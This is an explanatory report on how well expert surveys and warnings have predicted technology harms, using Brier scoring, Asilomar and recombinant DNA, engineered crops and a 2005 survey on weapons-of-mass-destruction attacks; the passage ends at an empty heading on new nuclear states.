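# Do expert surveys of a technology's harms predict which harms occur?

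## What counts as a correct prediction of harm

Governments, companies and research funders often ask experts what could go wrong with a new technology, usually before it has done much harm. Researchers call this expert elicitation when they collect the judgements by a set procedure, often as probabilities. One common form is the Delphi study, an anonymous survey in which the experts see the group's answers between rounds. Another is the horizon scan, in which a panel picks little-known issues it thinks are likely to matter later. Many surveys are simpler, with one questionnaire and one round. Experts have answered such questions about genetic engineering, bioterrorism, nanotechnology, the internet, threats to wildlife and artificial intelligence (AI), and in several of these fields enough time has passed to compare their answers with what happened.

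The comparison matters because readers tend to assume that experts predict harm better than other people do. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) point out that "expert" can mean someone whose judgement gets extra weight because of qualifications and experience, or someone who makes especially accurate forecasts. Surveys recruit experts in the first sense, though their readers hope for accurate forecasts. After reviewing evidence from several disciplines, Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement of risk plausibly deserves special standing, but only where the experts understand the local causes well. They add that experience builds skill only where people get clear feedback on their predictions. With a new technology, experts have little of that understanding or feedback. Direct evidence is also thin. Of eight studies that compared experts' risk estimates with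 lay people's, none measured which group was more accurate.

### Five kinds of answer

How much anyone can check later depends on what the researchers asked. The table sets out five kinds of answer, with invented questions.

| Kind of answer | Example of the question | What one can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Open list | What harms could this technology cause? | Whether anyone named a harm that later occurred |
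| Ranking | Put these ten harms in order of importance. | Whether harms near the top occurred more often, or did more damage, than those near the bottom |
| Concern rating | How worried are you about this harm, from 1 to 5? | Whether worry ran higher for the harms that occurred |
| Agreement with a scenario | Do you agree that this harm will be widespread by 2035? | Which respondents chose the right side, if "widespread" has a clear meaning |
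| Dated probability | What is the chance that this harm kills more than 100 people by the end of 2035? | Whether events happened as often as the figures implied, and whether the higher figures went to the harms that occurred |

Open lists are easy to lengthen. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier synthesis that gathered 1,725 documented AI risks from 74 frameworks. Almost any accident involving AI will resemble some entry in a collection of that size, so a match is weak evidence that the list predicted the harm. An accident that matched no entry would be more interesting, because the main use of an open list is to expose harms that nobody thought of.

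Rankings and concern ratings both tend to mix how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. An expert who puts the chance of an engineered pandemic at 1% may still rank it first and be very concerned about it. Ten years without one would not show that the expert was wrong. A ranking also doesn't include the probability of each harm, so the same ranking is compatible with all of the harms occurring or none of them.

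A probability with a date attached is easier to check against events than a rating of concern. Saeri and colleagues collected both in a Delphi study of 272 AI experts in late 2025, which asked how likely various levels of harm were over the next five years for each of 24 risks. The highest probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, assuming that organisations and governments carried on as before. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Deaths and financial losses can be counted, but the scale also had thresholds for intangible harms such as "authoritarian lock-in", and two honest judges in 2030 could disagree about whether those had been met. To settle such disputes in advance, forecasters write resolution criteria, which specify the rule, source and date that decide whether the event happened.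 A scorable question is one that has resolution criteria and whose answers can be given a numerical accuracy score.

Verbal estimates of likelihood are a poor substitute for numerical ones. Rae and Alexander cite research showing that people interpret phrases such as "medium likelihood" in widely different ways, so two experts who tick the same box may have different probabilities in mind. The verb in a survey question can also change the answer. Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, imagined being asked about a family trip next summer that he thought highly probable but had no present plans for. He would probably say yes if asked whether he "expected" to go, but would say no if asked whether he "planned" to.

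### Why the share who agree is not a probability

If 70% of experts agree that a harm will be widespread by 2035, the 70% is the share of experts who agree, not the probability that the harm will be widespread. Readers can easily confuse the two in surveys such as those that the Pew Research Center and Elon University ran on the future of the internet.

Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, worked out how much yes-or-no answers can reveal at best. He assumed that each respondent knows the true probability and answers "yes" when it exceeds one half. A "yes" then means only that the probability is between 50% and 100%, and a "no" that it is between 0% and 50%. If a share *s* of the respondents answers "yes", the average probability can be anywhere from *s*/2 to (1 + *s*)/2. For 70% agreement, the range is 35% to 85%. In Manski's own example, everyone puts the chance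 at 51%, so everyone answers "yes". The reverse case matters more for harms. If a hundred experts each see a 30% chance of disaster, they will all answer "no", and the survey will show no support for a danger that most governments would want to prepare for.

Manski wrote mainly about people predicting their own behaviour, but he noted that the reasoning covers any yes-or-no prediction, such as economists' answers about whether unemployment will rise. It also describes a best case, because it assumes that respondents mind a wrong "yes" as much as a wrong "no". An expert who dreads missing a disaster might agree with a scenario they consider only 20% likely. Real answers can also fall outside even these wide bounds. In autumn 1973, some American school leavers said in a survey that they expected to be taking vocational courses a year later. Only about 15% of them were, although Manski's assumptions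 imply that at least half should have been. Manski and Molinari recount that, partly because of such arguments, economists since the early 1990s have increasingly asked survey respondents for a percentage chance.

### Hits, false alarms and missed harms

Predictions of harm can be scored in much the same terms as weather forecasts. A hit is a harm that the experts predicted and that occurred. A false alarm is a harm that they predicted for a stated period but that did not occur in that period. A missed harm is one that occurred but that the survey did not name or the experts thought unlikely. Without a stated period, no prediction can be counted as a false alarm, because the harm may still occur.

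The meteorologists' guide by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research illustrates the count with an invented year of rain forecasts. The forecaster predicted rain on 120 days, and it rained on 82 of them. It also rained on 23 days when the forecast was dry. The forecaster therefore caught 82 of the 105 rainy days, a hit rate of 78%. The other 38 rain forecasts, about a third of the 120, were false alarms. Both numbers are necessary because a forecaster can raise the hit rate simply by predicting rain more often.

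A survey can score well without predicting which harms occur. Suppose 5 of 20 possible harms from a new technology occur within ten years. If the score counts only the harms that occurred, a panel that predicts all 20 gets a perfect score, even though its list is no help in deciding which 5 to prepare for. Counting every correct answer instead favors optimists when harms are uncommon. A panel that predicts none of the 20 is right about 15 of them, or 75%, despite missing every harm that occurred.

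### Scoring probabilities

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the most widely used remedy. In its now usual form the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which means every forecast was certain and wrong. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds the error for rain to the error for no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and need halving. After halving, the ten forecasts in its example score 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

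Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. If an expert believes the chance of a harm is p but reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), which is zero only when q equals p. Exaggerating the chance or playing it down therefore makes the expected score worse.

A forecast that gives each of the 20 harms a 25% probability scores (0.75)² on each of the 5 that occur and (0.25)² on each of the other 15, an average of 0.1875. A forecast that gives 60% to the 5 that occur and 10% to the rest has a lower average score, 0.0475.

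The gap between those results reflects two different qualities of a forecast, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About a quarter of the harms given 25% should happen, for example. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that roughly correspond to these qualities. In this example the score equals 0.1875, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for sorting the harms into groups in which harms occurred at different rates.

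| Stated probabilities for the 20 harms | Calibration penalty | Sorting credit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for all | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.7500 |
| 0% for all | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| 25% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 60% for five, of which three occur; 10% for the rest | 0.0008 | 0.0408 | 0.1475 |
| 60% for the five that occur; 10% for the rest | 0.0475 | 0.1875 | 0.0475 |

The panel that says 25% throughout is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its answers can't help anyone choose between harms. The panel in the bottom row is underconfident, since everything it put at 60% happened and nothing it put at 10% did, yet it has the best score because it perfectly separated the harms that occurred from those that didn't. Real experts might hope for a result like the one in the fourth row. A panel that misplaces its confidence, giving 60% to five harms that never occur and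 10% to everything else, scores 0.2975, which is worse than denying all 20.

The 25% in the third row is the base rate, or how often events of a given kind have occurred in the past. It is the benchmark because anyone can quote it without knowing anything about the particular case, so an expert panel should beat it. The base rate in the example was calculated in hindsight, and forecasters would not have known it in advance. Brier saw the same difficulty with rain and advised forecasters without skill to use the best estimate from climate records. In his example, using 20% instead of 30% would have made their scores only slightly worse. New technologies have no such records. The closest substitute is how often earlier warnings about other technologies came true, and whether gene splicing is a fair guide to language models is a matter of judgement.

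Rare harms are also hard to score. If one harm in a hundred occurs, a panel that gives every harm a 0% chance gets a Brier score of 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0, despite missing the one that occurred. A panel that gave each harm the base rate of 1% would get 0.0099. Because the scores are so close, anyone judging forecasts of catastrophes has to look at the individual misses too.

The outcome of a single forecast is also very weak evidence of its accuracy. If dangerous AI capabilities cause no catastrophe by late 2030, that will not show that the 21.5% forecast was wrong. A set of forecasts can be tested better. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody took further precautions, and those chances add up to at least 1.8 expected catastrophes. Five years without any would count against the panel, though more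 weakly than the sum suggests, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI-assisted biological attack could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Harms from one technology are also seldom independent, since a single war, law or technical failure can determine whether many of them occur. Saeri and colleagues describe their averages as summaries of expert belief, and do not present them as calibrated frequencies.

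### Unintended and unforeseen harms

If a survey names a harm that later occurs, that should count as a correct prediction even if nobody intended the harm. Only harms that the survey did not foresee should count as missed. Carmakers do not intend road deaths, for example, but insurers can forecast next year's number fairly precisely. Writers on technology often blur this distinction by using "unintended consequences" for everything that goes wrong. The sociologist Robert K. Merton instead used "unanticipated" in his 1936 paper "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Deliberate misuse is more complicated, because the attacker intends the harm and the technology's inventor does not, but either may have foreseen it.

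Merton gave several reasons why people fail to anticipate the results of their actions. Some are ignorance and error, including the assumption that what worked before will work again. Another is what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider what else may follow. This reason is relevant to surveys whose respondents build the technology. He also warned that it is hard to establish how far an action caused a later event. A prediction about social media and teenage depression, for example, is hard to score because the cause may be in dispute even when the depression is obvious.

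### Warnings that change the outcome

Merton's last reason is that a public prediction can change how people act, and so change the outcome. His example was Marx's prediction that workers would grow ever poorer, which helped to prevent that outcome by encouraging them to organise. A warning that fails to come true because people acted on it is a self-defeating forecast, and it can't be distinguished from a false alarm by checking only whether the harm occurred.

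The ozone layer is the clearest case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and international agreements later largely stopped their production. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without those agreements, in which production grew by 3% a year. In that world, the global average amount of ozone fell 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. The exact percentages depend on the model and the assumed growth, but laboratory work and measurements in the atmosphere had independently confirmed that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone.

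Few warnings come with evidence that good, yet defenders of any failed warning can claim that it prevented the harm. Before 1 January 2000, many specialists expected widespread failures in computers that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong, and the officials in charge credited their repair programmes. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) tested that claim by comparing countries. Italy had started late and repaired only critical systems, and much of Eastern Europe had done almost nothing, yet neither suffered serious failures. Defenders of the repairs replied that these countries depended less on computers or had borrowed American solutions. Quiggin found the first reply absurd for a country like Italy. In response to the second, he asked why Australia had not also borrowed solutions, for a fraction of the estimated A$12 billion it spent. He had been a public sceptic before the date,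 so he was also defending his own record, and he accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems. Still, his comparison is the right kind of test. Calling a failed warning self-defeating requires evidence that places that ignored it suffered, or a well-supported account of what would have happened if people had ignored it. Without either, the warning should count as a false alarm, though perhaps an uncertain one.

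Even a plain false alarm may have been worth raising. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research distinguishes a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happened, from its value, or how much it helps someone make a decision. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality and almost no value. By contrast, failing to predict fog at an airport can cost so much that forecasters may be justified in predicting it too often. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss. It is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss exceeds 2%. Acting on twenty warnings, each with a 5% chance of being right, would on average mean responding to nineteen false alarms and preventing one loss, spending $20 million to save $50 million.

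The same calculation shows why a warning needs an honest probability to be useful. At 1% the precaution would lose money, so an expert who says "likely" in both cases, to be on the safe side, withholds the number needed to decide whether to take the precaution.

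## Genetic engineering: feared hazards and the problems that came

Molecular biologists warned about genetic engineering almost as soon as it became possible, so their warning can now be checked against more than fifty years of evidence. They worried about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms, often so that a bacterium will copy it. In June 1971, Robert Pollack heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). Pollack feared that the result might cause cancer in people.

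Three years later, Berg led the call for caution. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They feared that the altered bacteria could spread among people and perhaps cause more cancer or other diseases. They called this a "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and gave no probability or date. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the pause, the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

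### The Asilomar conference

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, with some lawyers, journalists and officials, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether recombinant DNA research could resume. Participants debated openly and voted on a draft statement, which the organisers then revised. They were not surveyed, and nobody recorded how likely each participant thought each hazard was, so we cannot calculate Brier scores and can check only whether the hazards they named occurred.

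The participants agreed that most experiments should go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. DNA from mammals and birds required the second-highest level because it might contain hidden viruses. Most DNA from cold-blooded animals could be handled one level lower. The participants also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They put off some experiments, including any with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Berg and colleagues accepted that many hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect".

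The hazards proved smaller than feared. Twenty years after the Asilomar conference, Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, reported that researchers had done millions of experiments without incident and that nobody had documented a hazard to public health. Both had helped to organise the conference, so they were judging their own warning, and they wrote that the colleagues who had seen no risk were right.

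The evidence suggests that most recombinant DNA experiments would have been harmless even without the containment rules. In 1979 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health reported a direct test in which they gave mice *E. coli* carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus. The viral DNA was far less infectious in that form than as ordinary virus. Specialists in infectious disease also agreed that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not colonise a healthy gut. The strongest evidence came after governments relaxed the rules. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and some schools taught them, as Berg and Singer note, yet the feared diseases did not appear. If containment had been preventing them, they should have appeared then. This argument doesn't cover work with toxin genes and the most dangerous microbes, which governments still restrict, so nobody can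 say whether the warning about that work was false or the precautions succeeded.

Genetic engineering later caused cancer by a route that the 1974 signatories had not described. Around 2000, doctors in Paris and London used engineered viruses to carry a working gene into the cells of twenty boys born without effective immune systems. Five of them developed leukaemia and one died, because the virus had inserted its DNA near genes that control cell growth. The 1974 warning about viral DNA and cancer was worded too loosely to settle whether it predicted these cases. They fit a broad reading of it, but the signatories feared bacteria escaping into the population, and containing bacteria would not have protected patients whose doctors gave them the virus as treatment.

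The organisers deliberately left out ethical and legal questions, and the participants also set aside biological attacks, so it would be unfair to count these omissions as failures of foresight.

### Seven experts on oilseed rape

By the late 1990s, North American farmers were growing engineered crops on a large scale, and researchers had begun to question experts about them more systematically. Krayer von Krauss, Casman and Small (2004), in *Elicitation of Expert Judgments of Uncertainty in the Risk Assessment*, studied oilseed rape, or canola, engineered to survive the weedkiller glufosinate. The researchers asked experts how far they trusted the US Department of Agriculture's conclusion that this crop would have no negative impact on farming practices.

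*Uncertainty in policy relevant sciences* (Krayer von Krauss, 2006) lists the seven people interviewed in the spring of 2003: four government scientists from Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada, a geneticist from a Danish national laboratory, a public affairs director at Bayer Crop Science who had previously worked for the crop's developer, and one person who withheld their affiliation. The sample included no farmers or environmental campaigners, unless the person who withheld their affiliation was one.

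Each expert first reviewed a diagram of how the crop might cause harm. They then looked for hidden assumptions in the official assessment, scored the quality of its evidence, and suggested what it might have overlooked. Finally, they rated the uncertainty of each part from 0 (perfect knowledge) to 1 (total ignorance). A rating of 0.5 meant that the possible outcomes were known but their probabilities were not. The experts were not asked how likely any harm was.

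The timing also makes the answers hard to treat as forecasts. For most of the interview, the experts had to imagine themselves assessing the crop between 1996 and 1998, although they knew what had happened since. They gave their views as of 2003 only on the questions about overlooked effects.

The experts thought the evidence was strong that farmers could kill stray crop plants with other weedkillers, giving it an average of 89% of the maximum score. They thought the evidence was weaker on how well hybrids between the crop and its wild relatives would survive, giving it an average of 57%, with individual scores from 25% to 100%. Although many rated parts of the assessment as moderately uncertain, they rated its overall conclusion as fairly safe. None seemed worried about harms nobody had yet identified, which Krayer von Krauss suggests may reflect overconfidence or a fear of looking ignorant.

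He also had reason to doubt how carefully the experts had used the scales. In five of the interviews, the researchers gave the expert 100 poker chips to spend on reducing the uncertainties. Experts should have spent more chips on the gaps in knowledge they considered more important, but their spending matched their earlier ratings poorly.

The interviews nonetheless produced a list of possible harms that one can compare with later events.

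| Harm raised in 2003 | Specific enough to check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stray crop plants that survive several weedkillers | Yes, though no one said how many plants would count | Researchers had found them in Alberta in 1998, and found a few on North Dakota roadsides in 2010 |
| Hybrids with wild relatives that persist | Partly; no place or period | A gene for weedkiller tolerance lasted six years in a weedy relative in Quebec, but the hybrids became much rarer |
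| Extra costs because the weedkiller glyphosate no longer clears fields | Partly; no amount | Many farmers faced such costs, mostly because of resistant weeds rather than stray crop plants |
| Organic farmers losing their certification | Yes | A farm in Western Australia lost certification for most of its land in 2010, after engineered canola blew in from next door |
| Engineered genes passing to soil microbes | No; no one said what harm would follow | Researchers have documented no resulting harm |

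The experts deserve little credit for the first row, because it described something that had already happened. Whether they deserve credit for the second depends on whether the spread of a gene is itself a harm. A plant that tolerates a weedkiller has an advantage only where someone sprays that weedkiller, as the US assessors had argued, so the gene can spread without making a wild plant a worse weed. If a survey had asked experts only whether genes would reach wild plants, those who said yes would have been right in Quebec, but this wouldn't show that anyone was worse off.

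### Weeds, insects, allergies and butterflies

The largest weed problem came from natural selection. Farmers who grew crops engineered to tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate sprayed it year after year, and the rare weeds that could survive it multiplied, without needing any gene from the crop. In 1997 scientists at Monsanto, which sold both glyphosate and the crops, had argued that weeds were unlikely to evolve such resistance in the field. By 2001 researchers had reported resistant horseweed in Delaware soybean fields, and by the early 2020s they had found resistant populations of more than fifty species worldwide. Some evolved in orchards or on other land without engineered crops, so the technology is only partly to blame.

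Krayer von Krauss did not list weeds becoming resistant through repeated herbicide spraying among the main concerns from the interviews, even though this had already begun. This may be partly because the diagram used in the interviews traced harm only through stray crop plants and hybrids. Most of the experts said the diagram contained everything important. This report counts resistance as a harm the study missed, although other weed scientists had warned of it.

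Krayer von Krauss and colleagues asked only about effects on farming from one weedkiller-tolerant crop, so their interviews can't be used to test predictions about insects, allergies or wildlife. Other people warned about those, and some of their warnings were much easier to check. Entomologists expected insects to become resistant to Bt crops, which contain a bacterial gene for a protein that poisons certain pests. This prediction could be tested well because it concerned a measurable change in known species, and it was correct. By the early 2020s, around ten pest species had populations resistant enough to make some Bt crops less effective.

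Warnings about allergies had a different outcome. In the mid-1990s a seed company abandoned a soybean containing a Brazil nut gene after tests indicated that people with nut allergies would react to it. A later precaution failed. US regulators had approved StarLink, a type of Bt maize, only for animals because they could not rule out allergies, but in 2000 it turned up in taco shells. Government tests on people who reported reactions found no antibodies to the maize's Bt protein, although scientific advisers doubted that the tests were sensitive enough to be conclusive. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies compared North America with western Europe, where people eat far less engineered food, and found no sign that such food had increased food allergies.

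The best-known warning about other species concerned the monarch butterfly. In 1999 researchers at Cornell reported that more caterpillars died when they ate leaves dusted with Bt maize pollen. Field studies two years later found that most caterpillars encountered too little toxic pollen for it to matter. Engineered crops may have hurt the monarch anyway, because the glyphosate that farmers sprayed on tolerant crops also killed milkweed, the caterpillars' only food. Researchers still dispute how much of the butterfly's decline this explains. British field trials published in 2003 gave clearer evidence that the choice of weedkiller affects wildlife. Fields of engineered beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds and butterflies than conventional ones, while engineered maize fields had more weeds.

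People had predicted roughly the right kind of damage but the wrong cause for the leukaemia cases, the weeds and possibly the monarchs. Such a warning can still help in deciding what to monitor, but it is much less useful for choosing a precaution. For example, keeping crop pollen away from wild plants does not stop weeds from evolving resistance on their own.

### When the precautions get the credit

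As with the Y2K repairs, supporters of a warning that did not come true can credit the precautions. Some simple arithmetic shows when the absence of harm counts against that reply. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a hazard is real or imaginary, and that precautions would stop a real one nine times in ten. If precautions follow and no harm occurs, the chance that the hazard was real is

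0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

The result has barely moved from 50%. If nobody took precautions and a real hazard would cause harm nine times in ten, then seeing no harm would put 0.1 in the formula in place of 0.9, and the result would drop to 9%. The absence of harm is therefore strong evidence of a false alarm only where precautions were missing or weak. A survey would be easier to judge if it had asked for the chance of harm both with and without precautions.

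Insect resistance offers the best comparison among the crop warnings. From the start, US regulators required farmers to plant some ordinary cotton near Bt cotton. In these refuges, susceptible insects survive and breed with any resistant ones, which slows the spread of resistance. In Arizona, where most farmers complied, the pink bollworm remained susceptible for the ten years the state relied on refuges. In western India, where few farmers planted them, the same pest became resistant to the same toxin within about eight years. The countries also differed in their cotton varieties and growing seasons, so refuges may not explain the whole difference. Still, the harm occurred where people ignored the warning, which is consistent with a self-defeating forecast.

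The American swine flu programme of 1976 shows the opposite pattern. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix, the government set out to vaccinate the whole population. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the epidemic never came, though only 40 million of about 200 million Americans had the vaccine. Vaccination can't explain why the other 160 million escaped the epidemic, and it killed some people.

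In 1978, US regulators made bacon producers use less nitrite, a preservative that can form cancer-causing nitrosamines, and add compounds that block the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines. The rules clearly reduced exposure to the suspected cause, but showing that they prevented cancers would also require knowing how many cancers the earlier levels had been causing.

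### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

If most warnings about health and the environment turned out to be empty, that would be a reason to discount new ones. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 cases in which critics claimed that regulators had overreacted. They found the cases in published criticism and interviews with specialists. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They checked reviews by international bodies first, then reviews by national bodies, then individual studies.

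| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Regulation would swap one risk for another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease that the government expected to devastate the 1971 harvest. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced.

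The figures don't support so broad a conclusion. Hansen and colleagues wanted to know how often regulators overreact, so it made sense to exclude the 11 alarms that led to no regulation. Someone scoring predictions should include them. One is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which large studies have contradicted. The 32 unsettled cases, which include engineered organisms in general and the effect of Bt maize on monarch butterflies, could also turn out to be real hazards or false alarms. If all 43 were false alarms, the total would be 47 of the 88 rather than 4.

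In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that Hansen and colleagues had listed risks as "real" without proof of harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts and statistical associations as causes. At least one entry supports him. The list includes the theory that homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, causes clogged arteries, but in large trials, lowering it with vitamins did not reduce heart attacks. Other risks on the list, such as ozone depletion and second-hand smoke, are beyond serious dispute.

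Even if all 88 cases were classified correctly, they would not give the false alarm rate for expert warnings. The cases came from critics' complaints, so they leave out warnings that everyone accepted and warnings that people forgot. Measuring the rate would require a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew how they had turned out.

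## Bioterrorism: expert probabilities from 2005 and 2015

Unlike the scientists who warned about recombinant DNA, experts on weapons of mass destruction have given probabilities at least twice, each time for a ten-year period that has now ended.

Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, ran the earlier survey, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). He had co-written the 1991 law under which the United States paid to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, and he wanted more support for such work. He sent questionnaires to 132 specialists in late 2004 and early 2005 and received 85 replies. The respondents included former defence secretaries, weapons inspectors, diplomats and academics. Lugar chose people whose opinions he respected, from the political left and right, and excluded serving administration officials. He warned that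 the study was "not meant to be a scientific poll" of the field.

The experts gave percentages for four kinds of attack.

| Event in the question | Five years: mean (median) | Ten years: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) |
| "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) |
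| "a major chemical weapons terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) |
| A terrorist attack with a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material, "that affects a major portion of a city" | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) |

Individual answers varied widely. Four experts were certain of a nuclear attack within ten years, and one put the chance at zero. Of 79 experts, 32 put the chance of a biological attack over the same period at 40% or more, and three put it below 4%.

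### Scoring the attack forecasts

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reanalysed the survey for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They report that none of the four kinds of attack has occurred since 2005. If so, every outcome is 0, and the Brier score is simply the average of the squared probabilities. For the ten-year means it is

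(0.292² + 0.326² + 0.305² + 0.398²) / 4 = 0.11

The medians score better than the means, at about 0.07, because a few very high answers pulled the means up. A forecaster who always says 5% scores 0.0025.

We chose the 5% in hindsight, so a fairer comparison would use only what people knew in 2005. By then, six decades had passed without a nuclear attack. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from such a record, adds one imaginary decade with an attack and one without, which gives a 1/8 chance, or 12.5%, of an attack in the next decade. A forecaster who said 12.5% for all four attacks would have scored 0.016, still much better than the experts.

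*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) used historical data to put the chance of a chemical or biological attack as deadly as those of 11 September 2001 at 2.3% for the period the data covered, with a 90% interval from 0 to 8.5%. This figure is not a base rate for Lugar's questions, because it concerns far deadlier attacks than his "numerous fatalities".

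The scores suggest that the experts overestimated the risk, but the evidence is weak. If their mean answers were right and the four risks were independent, the chance of a decade without any of the attacks was

0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602 = 20%

The 5% forecaster would have put the chance of a quiet decade at 0.95⁴, or 81%. That is about four times the chance on the other view, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be about 80% confident in the 5% view.

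But the risks were not independent, as Lugar pointed out. The same terrorist groups might have sought several of these weapons, and the same police work might have stopped them. In the extreme case, any decade with one of the other attacks would also have had a dirty bomb, so the absence of all four kinds of attack would be no more informative than the absence of a dirty bomb alone. The experts' chance of a decade with no attacks would then have been 60%, against 95% under the rival 5% view, and the undecided person should be only 61% confident in the rival view.

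Booker and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They treated the spread of the experts' answers as a starting belief and updated it on the absence of attacks. The average probability of a nuclear attack within ten years fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offered this calculation as an illustration because they doubted that the survey was a sound starting point.

We also can't tell from the survey whether the experts could distinguish more likely attacks from less likely ones. They ranked a dirty bomb as the most likely attack, but there were no attacks to compare that ranking with.

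### "Major", "numerous" and "terrorist"

Whether such an attack occurred depends on how one reads the chemical question. In 2006 and 2007, insurgents in Iraq attached chlorine tanks to truck bombs. The gas made hundreds of people ill, but the explosions caused most of the deaths. These were terrorist attacks with a chemical weapon, but it is doubtful that the chemical "inflicted" numerous fatalities.

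In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The attack was plainly major, but it is hard to classify as "terrorist". The United States and other governments blamed the Syrian army, and the Hoover Institution (2025) lists Syria among the states that have recently used banned chemical weapons. An attack by a state isn't "terrorist" in the usual sense, though a nuclear attack by a state would have counted under Lugar's nuclear question, which did not specify the attacker.

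Even the deadline is uncertain. In August 2015, Islamic State fired mustard gas at the Syrian town of Marea. Lugar had published his report just over ten years earlier, and the experts had answered before that. The attack caused too few casualties for the date to matter, but people would have disputed whether a deadlier attack that month met the deadline.

On the most natural reading the answer is still no. Someone who counted Ghouta, however, would get very different scores.

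| Ten-year forecast | Brier score with no attacks | Brier score if the chemical attack counts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' means | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Experts' medians | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 5% for every attack | 0.0025 | 0.23 |
| 50% for every attack | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Counting the attack would make the experts' means more accurate than the 5% forecaster. One outcome matters this much because the survey asked about only four kinds of attack. The words "major" and "numerous" could also make outcomes hard to score. In 1995 a Japanese cult killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway, and in 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. If similar attacks had followed the survey, it would have been unclear whether they counted.

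A commission set up by the US Congress made a still looser prediction in December 2008. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* reports that the commission thought it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The prediction set no minimum number of casualties. In April 2013 someone mailed letters containing ricin, a poison made from castor beans, to President Obama and a senator, but no one was hurt. The letters might literally fulfil the prediction, although it is hard to believe that the commission had such harmless attacks in mind.

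### New nuclear states

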